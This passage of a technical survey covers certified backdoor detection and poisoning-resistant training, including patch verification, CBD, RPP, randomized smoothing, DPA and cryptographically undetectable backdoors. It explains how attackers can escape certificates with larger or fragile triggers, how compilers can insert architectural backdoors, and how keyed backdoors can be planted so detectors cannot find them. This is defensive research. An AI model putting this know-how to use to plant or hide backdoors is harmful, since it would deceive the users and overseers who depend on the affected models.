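Testing all ten targets does not increase the chance of falsely concluding that the network has no backdoor. If the network has a backdoor for one target, that false conclusion requires a mistake in that target's test.

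### Results on handwritten digits

Pham and Sun ran the full test on six small networks trained on clean MNIST images, using 3×3 patches. The networks had three hidden layers of 10 neurons or five of 50, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. Each target had a time limit of two hours on the smaller networks and ten hours on the larger ones.

At θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the method ruled out a backdoor for all ten targets on both ReLU networks and the smaller sigmoid network. It did so for nine of the ten targets on the larger sigmoid network. The larger tanh network used the full ten hours for every target in every setting, so the method proved nothing about it. Other settings took longer, as the times for the two ReLU networks show:

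| θ | K | Fewest groups needed | Average time, 3 layers of 10 | Average time, 5 layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 95 | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 150 | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 155 | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 80% | 10 | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (limit) |

The third column is calculated the same way as the 95. A patch with a lower success rate fools fewer groups, so the test needs more groups to rule it out.

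A separate experiment covered 51 networks, including one with 1,024 neurons per layer and convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. It proved safety for 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target. The six largest and most complex networks were proved safe for every target, taking between 6 minutes and 4 hours each.

This result is weak because each network had to pass on only one group of images, taken from the first 100 test images. Roughly 90 would remain after removing misclassified images and those already in the target class. A patch that works on 95% of images would fool all 90 only about 1% of the time, so showing that no patch fools them all is almost no evidence against such a patch. Only the small networks have a guarantee about success rates.

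Pham and Sun also tested whether the program could find real triggers. They poisoned 20% of the training data for 45 small networks with a white 3×3 square. The attack worked on 33 of them, and on all 33 the program recovered exactly that square, in 50 seconds on average. The test was easy because they gave the program only images on which they already knew the white square worked, information a defender would not have.

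### What the proof covers

The property has no clean accuracy condition, which corresponds to c = 0 in the full definition. It also does not depend on how an attacker might have inserted the backdoor.

The restriction on triggers is much more serious. A proof about 3×3 patches does not cover warping or faint patterns over the whole image. Pham and Sun expect the method to extend to blending if the blending strength is known, because blending is a linear operation. Reflections are harder because one would first have to model where the reflection falls in each image.

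They also suggest that a user who doesn't know a trigger's shape can verify a larger square that covers it, but for fixed patches, a proof about one size does not automatically cover smaller sizes, because a larger patch can be less successful than a smaller one. Suppose a network answers t when pixel A is white and pixel B equals pixel C, and B equals C in every clean image. Whitening A alone always makes the network answer t. A patch that covers both A and B must give B one fixed value, so it fails on every image in which C has a different value. The problem disappears if the extra pixels are the same in all images, as in the black corners of most digit images.

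The main test also averages over all source classes, so it can miss a patch that works on only one of them. The method can test one source class at a time by drawing groups from that class only, but a network with ten classes then needs 90 tests instead of ten. At the speed in the table's first row, with ten tests running at once, testing the larger ReLU network would take about two days.

Certifying a network for photographs would take far more computation. A 3×3 patch has 49,284 possible positions on a 224×224 image, 73 times as many as on a digit image. The computation needed to calculate the limits also grows with the square of the number of layers and, in the worst case, the cube of the widest layer's width.

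Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, also describe scalability and complexity as barriers to formal verification. Their survey covers backdoors that an attacker builds into a network's architecture, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. In one study they cite, such a backdoor still had an ASR of 96.2% after the experimenters reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data, while the ASR of an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%.

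A proof that accounts for every operation in the network would also cover an extra branch, regardless of who added it or why. But a malicious compiler can insert the branch while converting the network into the program that runs, and a proof about the original file does not cover that program. Childress and colleagues single this out as a particular difficulty for verification.

### A detector that measures the effect of noise

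*CBD* ("certified backdoor detector"; Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers the weaker kind of guarantee. The attacker may have complete control of training, and the defender has only the finished network and a small set of clean images.

A practical trigger should keep working when noise is added to the image, so there should be a large region around each triggered image where the network outputs t. If the trigger is small, the clean image lies close to this region, so adding noise to the clean image should also produce t unusually often.

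CBD measures this with the *local dominant probability*:

1. For each of the K classes, pick one image that the network assigns to that class.
2. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, 1,024 times, and record the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K images.
4. Take the largest of the K averages.

In a four-class network that noise hardly affects, each image keeps its own class, so the average for each class is 0.25. Suppose a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies of the three non-target images to t, while the fourth image stays in t. The average for t is then (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

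To judge what counts as high, the defender trains N *shadow models* of the same design as the suspect network on the small clean set and calculates the same number for each. These N values form the calibration set. If the suspect's value exceeds k of them, its *conformal p-value* is 1 − (1 + k)/(N + 1), which is small when few clean models score as high. CBD raises an alarm if the p-value is at most α, usually 5%. With 100 shadow models and α = 5%, the suspect's value must exceed at least 95 of the calibration values.

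The defender may also discard the m largest calibration values as outliers, on the grounds that some shadow models are badly trained. The p-value then uses N − m in place of N, and the count of values below the suspect's is capped at N − m. With N = 100 and m = 20, exceeding 76 of the original 100 values is enough.

### The trigger size below which detection is certain

CBD's theorem involves the *trigger robustness* π. For one image, this is the probability that the network still answers t after someone adds both the trigger and the noise, and π is the lowest such probability over the K images. Let s be the calibration value that the suspect has to exceed, and let Δ be the trigger's largest ℓ2 size on the K images. Detection is certain if

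Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof compares noise around the triggered image with noise around the clean one:

1. Around each triggered image, at least a share π of the noise leads to t.
2. Removing the trigger moves the centre of the noise by at most Δ.
3. The move does the most damage when the region that leads to t lies on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even then, at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the noise around the clean image leads to t.
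4. This holds for all K images, so the average for t is at least as large, and so is the local dominant probability.
5. If that number is greater than s, the detector raises an alarm. Solving for Δ gives the bound.

For example, if the calibration value s is 0.4 and the trigger robustness π is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282 and Φ⁻¹(0.4) is −0.253, so the bound is 1.535σ. Raising s to 0.6 lowers the bound to about 1.03σ. If π is no greater than s, the guarantee covers no trigger.

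Choosing a larger σ does not simply extend the guarantee, because more noise also tends to lower π and raise s.

The guarantee favours the defender in an unusual way, since smaller and more reliable triggers are easier to detect. An attacker can escape it with a larger or more fragile trigger. For example, with σ = 1.14, as in some of the CIFAR-10 experiments, a bound of 1.535σ is 1.75, and a 2×2 patch on a colour image can exceed this with an ℓ2 size of up to 3.5.

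Taking the lowest robustness over K images is also strict. If the trigger fails on one image out of 43, π may be close to zero even though the ASR is high. Calculating the bound in step 3 separately for each image and averaging the results would keep the proof valid and cover such a trigger in many cases. Averaging would not help much with a trigger aimed at one class in ten, because the image from that class can raise the average by at most 0.1.

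A defender cannot check the condition on a suspect network without knowing the trigger. But if CBD raises no alarm in the example, the theorem implies that no trigger with an ℓ2 size below 1.535σ has a robustness of 90% on all K images, for any target. This result applies only to those K images, not to the whole distribution D.

The theorem uses exact probabilities, but the certification procedure uses estimates from 1,024 noisy copies without allowing for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate could be off by about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

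### The bound on false alarms

A detector that always raised an alarm would detect every backdoor, so the guarantee needs a limit on false alarms. Xiang and colleagues prove such a limit, assuming that a shadow model's score is at least as likely to exceed any given level as the score of a clean network submitted for inspection.

They assume this because shadow models learn from much less data, so noise changes their answers more easily and their values tend to be higher. Histograms for four datasets support this. They also prove that, for a simplified two-class classifier, moving the decision boundary further from its best position raises the expected value. But the assumption could fail if an honest supplier's network is poorly trained or a defender has unusually good data.

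Given the assumption, the false-alarm rate is bounded in distribution by a Beta variable with parameters m + l + 1 and N − m − l, where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The variable is random because the shadow models are. For 100 shadow models and α = 5%, this gives:

| Outliers removed, m | Average of the bound | Level the false-alarm rate stays below with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 10% |
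| 20 | 25% | 32% |

Removing outliers therefore makes the guarantee of detection stronger and the guarantee against false alarms much weaker.

### Certified rates and measured rates

Xiang and colleagues created 50 backdoored networks for each of four image datasets, using triggers with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.75. A trigger of size 0.75 spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image changes each pixel value by about 3.5/255. If an attack's success rate was below 90%, or it reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%, they retrained or replaced it. They then repeated the experiment with trigger sizes between 0.75 and 1.5.

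The certified rate is the share of attacks that met the theorem's condition, which the experimenters could check because they knew the triggers. The measured rate is the share of attacks for which CBD detected the backdoor and identified the right target.

| Dataset | Certified, up to 0.75 | Measured, up to 0.75 | False alarms | Certified, 0.75 to 1.5 | Measured, 0.75 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
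| German traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 84% |

The false-alarm rates belong to the smaller triggers. CBD detected every attack that met the condition, as the theorem requires.

These are the best results across all the tested values of σ and m, so a user who has to choose those values in advance should expect somewhat worse results. On the first three datasets, the best certified rates for the smaller triggers came from removing 20 outliers. With that setting, the proven limit on the false alarm rate is about 25%, though the measured rates were 6% or lower.

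A second experiment is closer to practical use because it chose σ from the shadow models alone. It used 20 networks for each type of trigger. With 20 outliers removed, the rates were:

| Trigger | Traffic signs, measured / certified | SVHN, measured / certified | CIFAR-10, measured / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 90% / 15% | 95% / 65% | 75% / 25% |
| Chessboard | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
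| Blended noise | 95% / 35% | 90% / 80% | 60% / 40% |

The certified rates for patches are low because a patch has a large ℓ2 size. CBD also raised false alarms on 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks. Keeping all the calibration values reduced this to zero, but the measured rate for patches on CIFAR-10 then fell to 50% and the certified rate to 5%.

Used as an ordinary detector, CBD still detected 89% of these attacks on average, compared with 68% for Neural Cleanse, which also had false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%.

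CBD does not work on warping attacks such as WaNet, because noise disrupts their triggers. Xiang and colleagues argue that a user can defeat these attacks by classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote. On traffic signs and house numbers, the ASR dropped quickly at low noise levels with little loss of clean accuracy. This is a reasonable second defence, but CBD's theorem does not cover it.

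Training the shadow models takes most of the computing time. Each took less than a minute on the three smaller datasets and about 41 minutes on TinyImageNet, so the 50 used there would take about 34 hours on one graphics card. The defender can reuse them for other suspect networks of the same design and task.

### RPP and the limits of its certificate

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, apply a related idea to individual training examples, particularly when some classes are much larger than others. They train a preliminary network on the suspect dataset, then add noise to each example and measure how much the network's probabilities change. Each example's score is the largest change in any class's probability, averaged over several draws of noise.

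A poisoned example should have a low score because its trigger keeps working under noise. If the probability of t falls only from 99% to 97%, the change is 0.02, while a clean image might change by 0.3. RPP flags an example if its score is at or below a threshold, set at about the 5th percentile of scores on a clean calibration set.

The stated theorem says that detection is certain if the trigger is *large* enough:

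‖δ‖₂ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)).

Here δ is the change the trigger makes, and p is the probability of t on the triggered image without noise. p̄ is an upper limit on how often the network classifies the clean image as t under noise, and ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score.

The proof starts from the limit ζ on the score and deduces that the trigger must be at least this large. It therefore shows that a low score implies a large trigger, but the theorem needs the converse, which remains unproved. To use the formula, Lin and colleagues estimate ζ by the detection threshold. RPP by definition already flags any example whose score is below that threshold, so this estimate amounts to assuming that detection succeeds.

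RPP can miss a large trigger that is fragile under noise. Let σ = 1, p = 0.99, p̄ = 0.1 and the threshold be 0.05, so that the formula requires a size of at least about 2.84. Suppose a trigger of size 5 loses much of its effect under noise, and the probability of t falls to 0.5 on average. The trigger meets the size condition, but RPP does not flag it because its score is at least 0.49, well above the threshold.

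The theorem also explicitly assumes that noise always lowers the probability of t on a triggered image. In tests on CIFAR-10, this held for at least 99.6% of poisoned examples. The proof doesn't need the assumption, so the only difficulty is ζ. The proof uses the assumption only to remove an absolute value, and a number is never greater than its absolute value.

The estimate of p̄ adds another problem. It is an upper confidence limit on the frequency of the most common class among noisy copies of an image, and the experiments use only three copies. If all three get the same label, the limit is 100%, and a trigger of any size then counts as large enough under the formula.

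The paper's high "certification" rates, such as 90.4% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, are measured detection rates. They are useful evidence that RPP often works, but they are not the share of examples for which a proof guarantees detection. Trigger size does not seem to determine whether RPP succeeds. On balanced CIFAR-10 data, RPP detected 99.7% of poisoned examples whose triggers were smaller than 0.8, the minimum used elsewhere, although the attacker had to poison 10% of the data to make these triggers effective. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, the rate fell to 46.5%.

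The false-alarm bound has a sounder proof, but it requires the calibration and clean training examples to come from the same distribution. With 100 calibration examples and α = 5%, it limits the average false-alarm rate to about 6%. The measured rates reached 31.2%, so the experiments evidently did not meet that requirement. Different class proportions may be part of the reason, since rates on SVHN were between 2.9% and 11.6% when the calibration set had the same proportions as the training set. The preliminary network has also trained on the examples under inspection but not on the calibration set, which could make its answers on the inspected examples more stable and lower their scores.

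## Training methods that certify resistance to backdoors

RPP, the detector by Lin and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples so that a defender can remove them before training. A defender who controls training can instead leave them in and limit their influence, usually by training many models on noisy or partial copies of the data and taking a vote over their predictions.

The resulting certificates apply to one test input at a time. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a general form. Let g(Z, x) be the class that the whole procedure, training on the dataset Z and then voting, gives to the input x. The certificate states that g(Z′, x′) = g(Z, x) for every Z′ and x′ within four budgets:

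- the number m of training examples that the attacker changes
- the largest change to each of those images
- the permitted changes to their labels
- the largest change to the test input, which is the trigger radius r

### From certified inputs to a bound on attack success

Suppose a share v of source-class inputs have certified answers other than the target class t. Under any attack within the budgets, adding the trigger does not change those answers. The attack can succeed only on the other inputs, so its ASR is at most 1 − v, and the classifier has no backdoor of that size at any threshold a above 1 − v. The bound also holds for triggers that differ from input to input, because the certificate covers every x′ within r of x.

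Papers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that get the correct answer and a certificate at least as large as a stated budget. This figure can serve as v if it is measured on a source class, but not if it is averaged over all classes, because the average can be high even when the figure for one class is low.

One sample of test inputs is enough to estimate v for all attacks, because whether an input has a certificate doesn't depend on the attack. If 700 of 1,000 stop signs have a certificate, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that no permitted attack has an ASR above about 34%.

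### Smoothing the whole training process

*Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. Researchers developed it against adversarial examples, where only the test input needs noise. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to backdoors by treating the training set and the test input as one long input. With normally distributed noise, the method has five steps:

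1. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every training image.
2. Train a model on the noisy images.
3. Add noise to the test image and record the model's answer.
4. Repeat N times with new noise and a new model. The most common answer, A, is the prediction.
5. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence limit p_A on the probability of A and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other class.

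The prediction then stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² + ‖δ_test‖²) < R, where R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here δᵢ is the change to training image i and δ_test is the change to the test image. The formula measures the ℓ2 norm of all these changes together, so every poisoned image uses part of the same budget.

By the same reasoning as in CBD's proof, under an attack of total size d the probability of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and the probability of any other class is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The first bound is larger than the second whenever d < R.

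For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, which gives R = 0.64. If the attacker adds a pattern of size r to m training images and to the test image, the total perturbation has size r√(m + 1). The certificate covers patterns of size up to 0.19 when m = 10, and up to 0.10 when m = 40. If 60% of stop signs have a certificate this large for the answer "stop", no attack with 40 poisoned images and a trigger of size 0.10 has an ASR above 40%. This assumes that the attacker doesn't change the labels, because the noise was added only to images.

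Wang, Cao and colleagues used a different kind of noise, which they applied to labels as well as pixels. They reduced images of the digits 1 and 7 to black and white, then kept each pixel and label with probability 0.9 and flipped it otherwise. Their certificate covers a total number of changed values, which can be pixels or labels in the training set or pixels in the test image. With 100 training images and 10,000 small networks, the method correctly classified 36% of test images and certified them against two changes.

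The smallest possible dirty-label backdoor changes one pixel and the label of one training image, and the same pixel in the test image. This experiment could not have certified any image against those three changes. Certification would require a true vote share above 99.9314%, but even a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks establishes only that the share is at least 99.9309%, at the experiment's 99.9% confidence level. The paper concluded that existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

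### What RAB certifies

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds normally distributed noise to the training images of larger networks. Networks trained on noisy images do poorly on images without noise, so each network also adds its own noise pattern, determined by a hash of its file, to every test image. Adding the pattern raised certified accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from about 20% to about 80% at small radii. But because the pattern is fixed for each network, it is in effect part of the network and gives no certified protection against changes to the test image.

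RAB certifies that the model's prediction on a triggered input x′ would be the same if it had been trained without the attacker's patterns in the training images. This comparison keeps x′ and the attacker's labels fixed, so the certificate does not cover the effect of adding the trigger to the test input or changing the training labels.

Weber and colleagues designed RAB to ensure that an attacker gains nothing by planting a pattern in the training images. This doesn't bound the ASR, because RAB can certify the answer t for an x′ that would be classified as t even without the patterns in the training set. Their general theorem allows random noise on the test input, and using it would give the joint formula above.

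### Partitioning the training set

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many models each poisoned example can reach. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. Calculate a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. Train one model on each group.
3. Classify a test input by a vote of the k models, with ties going to the lower-numbered class.

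Each example's group depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example affects one group and at most one vote. If that vote switches from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. A prediction that wins by L votes therefore stays the same after up to ⌊L/2⌋ insertions or deletions, or ⌊(L − 1)/2⌋ if the runner-up would win a tie. Changing an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, since the new version may land in a different group.

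For example, suppose 150 of 250 models predict "stop", 60 predict "speed limit" and the rest are scattered. The lead of 90 guarantees that the prediction stays "stop" after up to 45 insertions or 22 changed images. The attacker may put anything in those images and give them any labels, because the certificate has no norm bound on training images. The certificate is also exact, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of error because it estimates probabilities from a sample of models. DPA requires deterministic training, so that a model stays the same if its group does. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each group and fix the random seeds.

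They certified at least half of test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Surviving 500 insertions requires a lead of at least 1,000 votes, so there must be at least 1,000 models, trained on an average of at most 60 images each. A network can learn to recognize handwritten digits fairly well from so few images, but it can't do the same for photographs, which probably explains most of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

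*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends DPA by training several models on each example, which can give larger certificates.

### A trigger reaches every model

Partitioning limits how many of the k models the poisoned data can affect, but a trigger changes the input to all of them. DPA's theorem compares two training sets on the same test input, so for a triggered input x′ it guarantees that the poisoned data give the same answer as the clean data would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that these defences cover backdoors under the extra assumption that the trigger fails when the training data are clean, which natural triggers violate.

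Certificates measured on clean test images also don't apply to the same images with a trigger added. A sticker might change the votes of even the models trained on clean data, turning a vote of 150 to 60 into 120 to 110, which would lower the certificate from 45 insertions to five.

Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, add cover for the trigger by combining DPA with noise on the test input. Rose and Oprea derive the same bound by another route. For normally distributed noise, it works as follows:

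1. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen model gives answer A on a noisy copy of x.
2. The poison reaches at most a share q of the models. Even if all of those had answered A, the others still give A with an average probability of at least (p − q)/(1 − q).
3. A trigger of ℓ2 size r lowers that average to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − q)/(1 − q)) − r/σ).
4. Assume that every poisoned model now votes against A, and multiply by 1 − q. If the result is above 1/2, the answer is still A.

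With 250 models, p = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the certificate covers these combinations:

| Inserted examples | Largest share of models reached | Trigger radius covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.21 |

If 70% of stop signs have p of at least 0.95 for "stop", no attack with 50 inserted examples and a trigger of size 0.6 has an attack success rate (ASR) above 30%. This bound also covers dirty-label attacks. The defender trains the 250 models once and can reuse them for any number of test images and noise draws.

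Saxena and colleagues also apply their framework to DP-SGD, a training algorithm that limits each example's influence on each training step and adds noise to that step.

Rose and Oprea's experiments use *bagging*, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. They also add noise to both the sample and the test image. If 260 of 13,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains two of them on average. The total ℓ2 size of the poison in the sample is then typically about √2 times the change to one image, compared with √260 times for a model trained on all the data. Much less noise is therefore enough.

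The experiment used the digits 1 and 7, with correct labels and an ℓ2 limit of 1 on the change to each poisoned image and to the test image. At a 2% poison fraction, certified accuracy was still above 45%, while RAB's certificate, converted to the same budgets, was useless beyond 0.5%. If the certified images were spread evenly over both digits, that certified accuracy would limit the attack success rate to 55%.

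BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, also combines bagging with noise on the training data and test input, but it measures a change by the number of values altered instead of by ℓ2 size. According to Rose and Oprea, it treats the label as one more feature, so it can certify dirty-label attacks only when features and labels have the same number of possible values. This rules out black-and-white images of ten digits, where each pixel has two possible values and the label has ten. Rose and Oprea's framework gives the same certificates as BagFlip where BagFlip applies, and also handles the other cases.

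### When the data are already poisoned

A defender who needs these methods probably has only the poisoned dataset Z′, not the clean dataset Z. The certificates still work because they limit the distance between the two datasets, which is the same in both directions. If the defender computes a certificate from Z′ and a triggered input x′, and the attacker's changes are within the certificate's limits, then the prediction on x′ is the one that training on Z would have given for the clean input x. The defender has to assume a limit on those changes because they can't tell from the votes how much of the dataset is poisoned.

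Bounding the ASR of the classifier trained on Z′ is easier if the method adds noise to the test input. The defender uses Z′ to compute certificates for clean test images. Adding a trigger changes only the test image, so only the trigger has to fit within the certified radius, however much poison Z′ contains. If the classifier has learned a backdoor with a small trigger, few source images will have a certified radius large enough to cover the trigger, and the bound on the ASR will be weak.

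A bound on all attacks against the unknown clean set Z must allow for 2m changed training examples, twice the training budget, because Z may differ from Z′ in m examples and another attack might change m different ones.

### The cost in accuracy and training

The table gives results for RAB and for a variant of DPA. The RAB figures are for triggers with an ℓ2 size of 0.1, and the ranges cover three types of trigger.

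| Method and data | Budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy, with defence | Clean accuracy, without | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAB, MNIST | Size 0.1 | 23–24% | 92.6% | 93% | 1,000 |
| RAB, CIFAR-10 | Size 0.1 | 24–25% | 57% | 59–61% | 1,000 |
| RAB, ImageNette | Size 0.1 | 9–16% | 92% | 93–95% | 200 |
| DPA variant, MNIST | 600 changed labels | At least 50% | Over 93% | Not given | At least 1,200 |

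Weber and colleagues computed certified accuracy only on triggered images that had fooled an undefended network, so their figures would probably be higher over all images. RAB classified about 40% of these triggered images correctly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the certificates cover a little over half of those correct classifications.

The DPA variant assumes the attacker changes only labels, so each model can train on all the images but only its own group's labels. This helps keep clean accuracy high, but the certificate does not cover a trigger pasted onto training images.

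Ordinary DPA gives each example to a single model, so training all k models processes about as much data as training one network normally, whereas RAB trains every model on the full training set. Weber and colleagues reduced the computation by starting from pretrained networks and fine-tuning them on only 0.1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, which for CIFAR-10 is 50 images. Even if all 1,000 of their CIFAR-10 networks agreed, R would be about 0.49, enough to cover a pattern of size 0.1 in at most 24 of those 50 images.

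For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by comparing it with stored examples, the vote can be calculated exactly without training any models. Certified accuracy was 33% to 42% on a spam-email dataset, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. But on MNIST images, certified accuracy was below 2%.

Adding more noise enlarges the certificates but makes the task harder to learn. Weber and colleagues found that more noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at larger ones. Rose and Oprea found that adding noise to labels improved on plain bagging only for two-class tasks, presumably because a wrong label is more misleading than a noisy image.

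### Are the certified sizes too small?

The budgets are far below those of most attacks. A change of ℓ2 size 0.1 spread evenly over a 28×28 digit image alters each pixel by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The faint chessboard that Xiang and colleagues used has a size of 0.2, and a 3×3 patch on a colour image can reach 5.2. Even Rose and Oprea's limit of 1 excludes a white 3×3 square on a digit's black background, because the square has a size of 3.

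The guarantees also cover only small numbers of poisoned examples, at least for photographs. DPA's guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions, whereas Yu and colleagues' experiments used 500 poisoned images.

Levine and Feizi make this objection to RAB, noting that its largest reported certificate for two-digit MNIST amounts to two pixels across a training set of 13,007 images. DPA avoids the problem on the training side by counting examples instead of measuring how much each one changed. Rose and Oprea's results suggest that little is lost by doing so. In their MNIST experiments without triggers, limiting the change to each poisoned image to size 1 improved the certificates substantially, but with a limit of size 2 they were nearly the same as with no limit.

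Weber and colleagues present RAB as an early step. They argue that a certificate covers every pattern of a given size, including ones nobody has tried. They suggest extending it to image transformations that norms don't describe well.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a different justification for certifying resistance to only small numbers of poisoned examples. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input accurately, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If classifying a photograph takes 1,000 examples, a training set of 50,000 images makes 50 groups, and even a unanimous vote survives at most 25 insertions. If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible method, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. Better certificates would then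 have to come mainly from learners that need less data. This is a reasonable justification for the limit on poisoned examples, but the conjecture doesn't address the size of the trigger at test time.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues against relying on norms for certification. A certificate in one norm may not help against a trigger that is small in another, and some small changes should alter the answer, such as a horizontal line that turns a 1 into a 7. The paper also objects that certification fails against physical triggers and semantic ones, where the trigger can be an ordinary feature of the scene. This objection holds for certificates that only limit changes to the test image. But if the feature is already in the image, the attacker doesn't need to change the image, and DPA's certificate for it holds without any trigger radius.

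## Limits on detecting backdoors

Certified detectors for trained networks cover only some triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### A backdoor with a secret key

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could keep a secret way of getting any application approved by altering a few minor digits in it, and sell this service to applicants.

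Goldwasser and colleagues define such a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, for classifiers with the labels 1 and −1:

- *Backdoor* takes samples from D and returns a classifier f and a secret key.
- *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

For every x in a stated set of inputs, f(x′) must equal −f(x). Both algorithms must be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security.

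This definition has no target class, because Activate reverses the classifier's output. This makes little difference when there are only two classes. If Activate works on every source input, it sends exactly the correctly classified ones to the other class, so the attack success rate equals the clean accuracy on the source class.

Activate may change each input differently, so the corresponding set 𝒯 includes input-specific triggers.

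This definition differs most from the full definition in its use of a key. Whoever holds the key must be able to compute the triggered input quickly. The full definition counts a network as backdoored if a working trigger function exists, even if nobody could find it.

### What undetectable means

The definition of undetectability compares the networks that Backdoor returns with those from an honest training algorithm. A detector's *advantage* is the difference between the rates at which it flags the two kinds of network. For example, a detector that flags 60% of backdoored networks and 55% of honest ones has an advantage of 5 percentage points. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

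*Black-box* undetectability applies to detectors that can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while *white-box* undetectability applies to detectors that receive the complete network, including its weights.

Neither version needs a separate condition on clean accuracy, because if backdoored networks were noticeably less accurate than honest ones, a detector could tell them apart with a test set. Natural triggers don't affect the definition either, because it depends only on whether the two kinds of network look different.

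Goldwasser and colleagues also define a *non-replicable* backdoor, for which seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to produce new ones.

### Which networks the theorems cover

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives its most general theorem under the assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). For every training procedure, there is then a black-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor whose trigger changes at most n + 1 coordinates of the input. Even someone with the full network cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original without the key, but they might still see from the network's structure that someone has tampered with it.

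The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class, networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features where training adjusts only the output layer. It assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard even for quantum computers. The theorem holds even if the detector has access to both the weights and the training data.

For inputs with d coordinates and any whole number c, the trigger changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has an ℓ2 size of 2d^(1/(2c)). With c = 2, it would change at most 388 values in a 224×224 colour image, with an ℓ2 size of about 39. The altered values would typically change by at least 2, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The theorem allows any real numbers as inputs, so it does not guarantee that the triggered input is a valid image.

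This trigger is also one fixed pattern, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can reuse the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The result assumes that it is hard to detect whether random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction involving few coordinates, a problem called *sparse PCA*.

An undetectable backdoor key is not necessarily useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the cosine networks, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

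*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the supplier obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. The theorem assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which means that if two equally large programs always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The backdoor is non-replicable, and its trigger can be as small as the attacker likes in ℓ∞. Bogdanov and colleagues consider indistinguishability obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

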